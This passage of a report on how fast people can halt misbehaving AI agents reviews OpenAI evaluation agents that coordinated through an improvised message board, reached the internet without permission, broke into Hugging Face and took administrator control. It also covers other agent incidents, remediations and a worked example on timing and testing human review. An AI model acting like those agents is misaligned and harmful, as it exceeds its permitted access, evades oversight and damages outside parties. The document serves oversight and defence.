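| May 26 to June 27 | 32 | One team had seen the problem, but OpenAI reports no response |
| June 27 to July 5 | 8 | On-call staff had decided against stopping the run |
| July 5 to July 7 | 2 | OpenAI had paused some evaluations |
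| July 7 to July 11 | 4 | The agents were running again, and no alert came |

In the first period, the information seems not to have reached the people who needed it. An internal team had seen the agents' message board in May, and the responders on June 27 had connected it to the network scan. Yet on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered.

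The June 27 decision is the most troubling step because it was wrong even though nothing suggests that it was slow. A check against a response-time budget would have shown a prompt alert, an investigation and an answer, but the run continued until the outage. An audit should therefore record what people decided as well as how long they took.

There was a reasonable case for letting the run continue. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so a network scan could have looked like part of the job, and no outside company had reported any damage. But it isn't clear that the staff reasoned this way. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a review on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

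### What a faster reviewer would have changed

Faster review at OpenAI would not have protected Hugging Face. On June 27, a faster reviewer would have made the same judgement sooner. There was no alert to review from July 8 to July 13, and by July 19 the attack had been over for six days.

A faster halt would have helped OpenAI itself on July 19. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. They took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. An agent solved a challenge from the test at 17:34, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. If staff had begun within two and a half hours of the alert, they could have prevented most of these actions.

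Reviewers at Hugging Face had less time. The agents extracted the first data at 04:38 on July 11 and posted working company credentials to their message board 26 minutes later. They ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07. By 22:43, according to noze, they had administrator access to several groups of servers.

So there were 26 minutes to stop the agents from sharing the credentials, but more than 11 hours to take the affected service offline before the agents could run commands on it. A person could have met the second deadline, though July 11 was a Saturday. Several of Hugging Face's security tools had raised signals, but the signals' priority didn't rise as it should have, and nobody connected them during the attack. Without the time of the first signal, it's impossible to say how much a faster reviewer could have prevented.

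Hugging Face also benefited from an unexplained stop at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them, but don't know which. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from July 11 and only 3,892 from July 12. The remaining agents still downloaded private source code early on July 13, shortly before Hugging Face locked them out.

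Faster communication between the companies might have helped more than faster review. *The Law of Stop* points out that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, so its halt protected only its own systems. On July 19, agents in a separate OpenAI test used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator control of the shared service. If OpenAI had learned on July 13 that its agents were responsible, it would have had six days to remove that material.

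The companies spoke before they made the connection. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk by OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, but OpenAI doesn't say when. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

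### What an automatic stop would have changed

If OpenAI had automatically stopped any test in which an agent used the internet without permission, it would have stopped this one on July 8, more than 76 hours before the break-in. That would almost certainly have prevented the break-in. A person could also have stopped the test in time. Even if the alert had taken half an hour and the decision another hour, 75 hours would have remained. Unlike the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, this attack left people enough time to intervene, provided that they heard about it and were prepared to act.

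The benefit of an automatic stop on May 26 is less certain, because the agents then were in different runs. According to Willison, the model that later led the attack started training on June 11. It could read messages that earlier agents had left, and OpenAI believes training reinforced the model's use of such improvised channels. Stopping the May run would have achieved little by itself, but the new model might never have learned to use these channels if OpenAI had also investigated, removed the messages and closed the channel.

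An automatic stop on June 27 would have ended the run that on-call staff allowed to continue. But a stop achieves little if people restart the system too soon, as OpenAI did in July. After the outage, it found a serious compromise, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing two days later. Agents reached the internet about three hours after the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined.

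Another warning came before the restart. On July 6, less than 12 hours after the rebuilt service came online, it blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed. A restart rule could have required staff to explain such attempts and test the repaired system with a few agents before launching tens of thousands.

An automatic rule needs a precise trigger, such as an agent reaching an address outside its permitted list. Some of OpenAI's other tests allowed internet access, and scanning can be legitimate in a cybersecurity test. Dubach similarly recommends stopping a run when it crosses such a boundary, even if the behaviour is scientifically interesting.

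Pausing only the agent that prompted the stop wouldn't have worked here, because the agents were sharing what they learned. Pausing one agent normally wastes far less computing time than stopping a whole evaluation, but once there is evidence that agents are cooperating without permission, the stop should cover all of them.

### Two other delays

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government didn't hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

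In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, which probably limited the harm. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

A faster stop button would probably have made little difference to the false tip, because submitting a form takes moments. The delay mattered because the police couldn't check for consequences they didn't know about. The two months include both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it took to report it. Better monitoring would speed up discovery, while prompt reporting depends on having a contact and a deadline. An audit should therefore record when the company learned of the problem and when it told the people affected.

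The audit should also record which activity it covered. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test sessions but missed the January 2026 incident. According to Raftari, the company found the incident only after examining sessions that this review had left out.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down, on the same day, the service that ran its training environments. Some training later resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks. On July 25, OpenAI ended all training and use of the internal model that had led the attack.

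The company has since restricted internet access from its research systems and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations. Besides the Control Room stop system, it is preparing a procedure that specifies who decides whether to pause or restart evaluations.

The most important change for a response-time budget is that OpenAI now expects teams to pause worrying activity unless they can conclusively show that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitor identifies the activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false.

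This rule would probably have changed the outcome on June 27, if the scan had counted as severe enough. The responders had confirmed that the scan was real, so they couldn't have dismissed the alert as false and would have had to pause the run. A less severe alert might wait until Monday if it came on a weekend, and June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. With 30 minutes to decide, the team would still have had at least 23 hours before the break-in. But incidents are easier to catch in hindsight, and staff took two and a half hours to end the training run that went wrong in September.

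Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar improvement. A high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company also closed the weaknesses that let the agents in and tightened the controls on its servers.

Anthropic's changes followed incidents in its own tests. According to Raftari, it paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It now checks the test environment before a run, gives models explicit limits and monitors their network activity. In October, after reporting the false police tip and other unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

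Anthropic also introduced checks that a test's tasks can be solved. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Removing impossible tasks should therefore give agents less reason to look for a way out, although Wijk and colleagues caution that impossible tasks aren't always easy to identify. Agents could also be allowed to report that they are stuck and end the run.

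## A complete budget worked through and tested

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out their delays after the attack. A company can measure its own delays beforehand by writing a budget for each harmful action and testing it with planted cases. The example below uses illustrative figures for a company whose agent pays supplier invoices.

### The same agent by day and at night

The agent matches each invoice to an order and submits the payment. The payment system holds the money for 30 minutes and then sends it, after which the company can't count on getting it back. The harm to prevent is a payment to a criminal who has emailed the agent new bank details for a real supplier.

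A monitor compares each payment with earlier ones and pages a reviewer if something looks wrong. The reviewers are at their desks during the day, but at night one reviewer is on call at home and needs an extra 15 minutes to wake up, log in and open the alert.

| Step | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the payment | 1 min | 1 min |
| Page reaches the reviewer | 2 min | 2 min |
| On-call reviewer gets to a screen | – | 15 min |
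| Alert waits in the queue and the reviewer judges it | 12 min | 12 min |
| Payment system cancels the payment | 1 min | 1 min |
| **Time required** | **16 min** | **31 min** |
| **Time available** | **30 min** | **30 min** |
| **Margin** | **14 min** | **−1 min** |

The company's minimum margin is 9 minutes, enough for a reviewer who checks the wrong supplier's record to start again. The daytime budget has room for this, but at night the payment goes out a minute before the cancellation even if nobody makes a mistake.

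Using an average would have hidden the problem, because if a quarter of the payments go out at night, the average time required is about 20 minutes, which looks safe.

### Four ways to fix the night budget

| Remedy at night | Time available | Time required | Margin | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold payments for 45 minutes | 45 min | 31 min | 14 min | Every payment leaves 15 minutes later |
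| Limit payments to $10,000 a night in total | 30 min | 31 min | −1 min | Larger payments wait until morning |
| Staff a night shift | 30 min | 16 min | 14 min | 84 paid hours a week |
| Pause flagged payments automatically | 30 min | 2 min | 28 min | Flagged payments wait until someone answers |

The simplest remedy is the longer hold, which has to last at least 40 minutes to cover the 31 minutes and the minimum margin. Few suppliers care whether their money leaves at 2:00 or 2:15 a.m., unless the delay makes the payment miss a bank's cut-off. But if the reviewer sleeps through the page, the payment still goes out.

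A payment limit reduces the loss from a late halt, though it doesn't give anyone more time. It has to apply to the total paid over the whole night, because an agent with a limit of $1,000 per payment could still send 60 payments. It is also the only one of these remedies that reduces the loss from a fraud the monitor never flags.

Staffing a 12-hour shift seven nights a week takes more than two full-time employees, who may have very little to do. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, notes that people watching for something rare often perform worse within 30 minutes.

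An automatic pause takes effect after 2 minutes and holds a flagged payment until a person decides. If the reviewer answers as usual, a false alarm delays a legitimate payment by only about a minute, from minute 30 to minute 31. But if the pause fails, the payment leaves about a minute before the reviewer answers.

The company would do best to combine the pause with the 45-minute hold, so that a reviewer can still cancel the payment if the pause fails. It should add the nightly limit for frauds the monitor misses, and keep all payments on hold whenever the monitor is down. A night shift would be worth its cost only if the reviewers had other urgent work.

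### Why the percentiles of the steps don't add up

Each duration in the budget should be a high percentile, so that the budget covers slow responses. If 12 minutes is the 95th percentile for the queue and review, only one alert in twenty takes longer, compared with half of alerts if 12 minutes is the median.

A designer might then add the 95th percentiles of the steps and expect to get the 95th percentile of the total, but the sum is usually wrong. It can be too high, because independent steps are seldom slow at the same time. Suppose the on-call reviewer takes 9 minutes on average to reach a screen, with a 95th percentile of 15, and the queue and review take 8 minutes on average, with a 95th percentile of 12. If both times follow a bell curve and neither affects the other, the 95th percentile of the two together is

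$$(9 + 8) + \sqrt{6^2 + 4^2} \approx 24 \text{ minutes}$$

The 6 and 4 are the gaps between each average and its 95th percentile. Simple addition gives 27 minutes. With the other steps fixed, the night total would be about 28 minutes instead of 31, which is still too long for a 30-minute hold with a 9-minute margin.

Adding the 95th percentiles of each stage can also give a total that is too low, which is more dangerous. Suppose that by day the page takes 2 minutes in 96% of cases, but 20 minutes in the other 4% because the first message fails. The queue and review take 12 minutes in 96% of cases and 30 minutes in the other 4%. The 95th percentiles are 2 and 12 minutes, so the budget for these stages is 14 minutes. But if the delays are independent, 7.8% of alerts meet at least one of them, and the 95th percentile of the combined time is 32 minutes. Including the monitor and the cancellation,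 the budget would be 16 minutes when the true figure was 34.

Steps may also slow down together. For example, a network fault could delay the page and fill the queue with other alerts. If the slow times always coincided, the steps' percentiles would add up exactly to the same percentile of the total time.

The company can avoid these problems by timing the whole chain. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2013) gives a similar warning about nuclear safety calculations. In one of its simulated examples, each of two results stayed within its limit in 98 of 100 runs, but both did so in 96. Those runs support 95% confidence that each result stays within its limit at least 93.8% of the time, but that both do so at least 91.1% of the time. A company that tests its pager one week and its reviewers the next could overestimate the reliability of the whole chain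 in the same way.

### How airports test their screeners

Airports have planted test cases in real work for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, software adds a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. If a security screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether it was a test. The planted images also help keep screeners alert.

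Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Each screener needed about 100 tests before the scores gave even a rough indication of who was better. By the last half-year they needed 189, because most were finding nearly all the images and their scores differed less. They may have improved or begun to recognise the images.

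The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of the items in 1,184 of these covert tests. Those who found more of the planted images also caught more real items, so the image scores are useful for comparing screeners. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of the planted images to find 90% of real threats.

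One possible reason is that some planted images look fake. A bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a tray of straight objects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport. About one image in six had a visibly odd alignment, which made the threat easier to find. They estimate that without these flaws the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. This effect is small, but a company's fake invoices could be much easier to spot if they were all for round sums from unknown suppliers.

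Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of test items that represent what screeners have to find. If a company kept reusing the same ten fake invoices, its reviewers would soon recognize them, and the test would no longer measure how well they spot new ones.

Planted images test only whether a screener recognises a threat on the screen, while covert tests can also cover searches of bags and people. The company needs both kinds of test. It can test reviewers' judgement often, because putting a suspicious payment straight into their queue takes little effort. Less often, it should run a full drill that begins with the payment and includes the monitor, the pager and the cancellation.

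### Running a drill

Raftari suggests planting prohibited or ambiguous proposals among an agent's real ones, then measuring how often reviewers reject them, how long they take and how heavy their workload is. For the invoice agent, a full drill could work like this:

1. Someone outside the review team picks a case at random from a varied list, such as changed bank details, an inflated amount or a duplicate invoice.
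2. At a random time, the tester submits the payment through the agent's own account. The receiving bank account belongs to the company, so a late halt loses no money.
3. The clock starts when the payment system accepts the payment, and every later step gets a time stamp.
4. The clock stops when the payment system confirms the cancellation. A reviewer's click on "cancel" isn't enough.

The tester submits the payment instead of the agent, because the agent might recognise the fraud and refuse to pay, which would leave the halt untested. A case counts as a failure if the monitor misses it, the reviewer approves it or the cancellation comes after the hold would have ended. At night the limit is 45 minutes, even if the automatic pause kept the money from leaving, because otherwise slow responses would go unnoticed.

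The company should test its ordinary reviewers, for the same reason that airline pilots are better test subjects than test pilots. The reviewers can know that the company runs drills, as the airport's screeners did, but not when. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fire guide says that a test should start with people where they normally are and include the time they need to finish any job they can't drop. It also says not to fix a plant's persistent faults just for the test. If the on-call reviewer's laptop usually takes four minutes to connect, the company should leave it that way for the drill.

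The drills also need a realistic workload. CASRA describes a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after only ten minutes when they were busy. The company should run some drills at the end of the month, when invoices pile up, and leave the usual false alarms in the queue.

Reviewers could pass every drill by cancelling everything, so the company also needs to count how many legitimate payments they cancel, including legitimate payments that look odd. The airport study couldn't measure false alarms properly because its data didn't separate them from bags that screeners rejected for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid.

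### What 59 successes show

If the chain halts a share *R* of harmful payments in time, the chance that it halts *n* in a row is *Rⁿ*. To be confident at level *C* that the true share is at least *R*, the company needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

successes with no failures, which rounds up to 59. If the true share were 95% or less, 59 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, calls this the success run theorem and describes it as one of the most common ways to justify a sample size for pass-or-fail tests. It depends on several assumptions:

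- The planted cases represent the harmful payments the company will really face.
- Each case has the same chance of success, and one result doesn't affect another. A reviewer who warns colleagues that drills are under way breaks this assumption.
- The company fixes the number of cases in advance and counts all of them.
- The agent, the monitor and the staffing stay the same during the test and afterwards.

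Starting again after a failure breaks the third assumption. A chain that halts exactly 95% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing one batch of 59, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. A company that expects an occasional failure can instead plan a 100-case test that allows one, since according to Pál and Makai, 99 successes in 100 cases also support the 95% claim. A chain that really halts 99% of cases would pass the 100-case test 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the 59-case test.

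Day and night need separate tests because the chain is different. If the company ran 50 cases by day and 9 at night, 9 successes at night would show only that the night chain halts at least 72% of cases. Running 59 cases at night would take about two months at one drill a night.

A pass still allows one harmful payment in twenty to get through. The test can also miss a rare weakness. Pál and Makai simulated a device that was unsafe in 1% of its states, and 55 of 100 batches of 59 runs found no problem. If payments in foreign currency made up 1% of the cases and always failed, the company would probably not notice. It should test such cases separately if they could be expensive.

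The 59 cases are also too few to assess individual reviewers well. With 12 people on the rota, each would handle about five, far fewer than the 100 per person needed for a rough comparison of airport screeners.

The drills also solve the problem of adding percentiles. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes how nuclear engineers commonly run a computer model 59 times and use the most extreme result as a limit. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of all results will fall within that limit. If the slowest of 59 night halts takes 34 minutes, the company can use that as the time required for the whole chain. Adding the 9-minute margin gives 43 minutes, just within the 45-minute hold.

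This limit tends to be well above the true 95th percentile, so it may make the hold longer than necessary. It also depends partly on luck, since a second batch would have an even chance of producing a slower time. With only two minutes to spare, the company might prefer a 60-minute hold.

If the chain fails, the company may be able to justify a longer time limit instead of redesigning the chain. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets a plant's owner argue that the calculated time available was too cautious. The company could make the same argument if its bank reliably recalled payments for up to an hour after they left, but it would need evidence that these recalls work.

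### When to test again and what to record

The result applies only to the system that the company tested. These changes should trigger a new test:

- **a new model for the agent, or a new monitor**
- **a new alert threshold**, which changes what reviewers see and how often
- **a new tool or permission**, such as letting the agent edit supplier records, which could make a false bank account look familiar to the monitor
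- **a new staffing pattern**, such as fewer reviewers or an on-call team in another country
- **a change to the hold or the cancel function**
- **many more alerts** than the reviewers had during the drills
- **a real halt that came late**, or a harmful payment that nobody stopped.

Periodic tests are useful even when nothing is known to have changed. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends them for complex actions, partly to check that conditions at the plant haven't gradually changed.

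If the company replaces its model every few months, a two-month test takes up much of the time each model is in use. The company could run ten cases right after each change, which would quickly expose a serious fault, but ten successes only support a claim that the success rate is at least 74%. Until it has finished all 59 cases, the company should lower the nightly limit or require approval for every large payment.

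The written record should let someone who wasn't involved check the budget and repeat the test. Raftari proposes an authorisation record for each evaluation of an agent. It covers the agent's objective, the model and its version, the tools and credentials, the monitoring, the conditions for stopping and the people responsible. For a response-time budget, the company should add:

- the harm, the point of no return and the evidence for the time available
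- the time for each step, its percentile, and the hours and workload in which the company measured it
- the minimum margin and the mistake it is meant to cover
- every drill, with its time stamps, its difficulty and the number of reviewers on duty
- the changes that would make the result out of date, and who has to watch for them.

The record should include each case's difficulty because it can affect the results more than anything the reviewers do. In the airport's covert tests, the odds of finding an item were about eight times higher in the easiest tests than in the hardest. The tester should list the cases and their difficulty before the first drill, so that nobody can later dismiss a failure as unrealistic.
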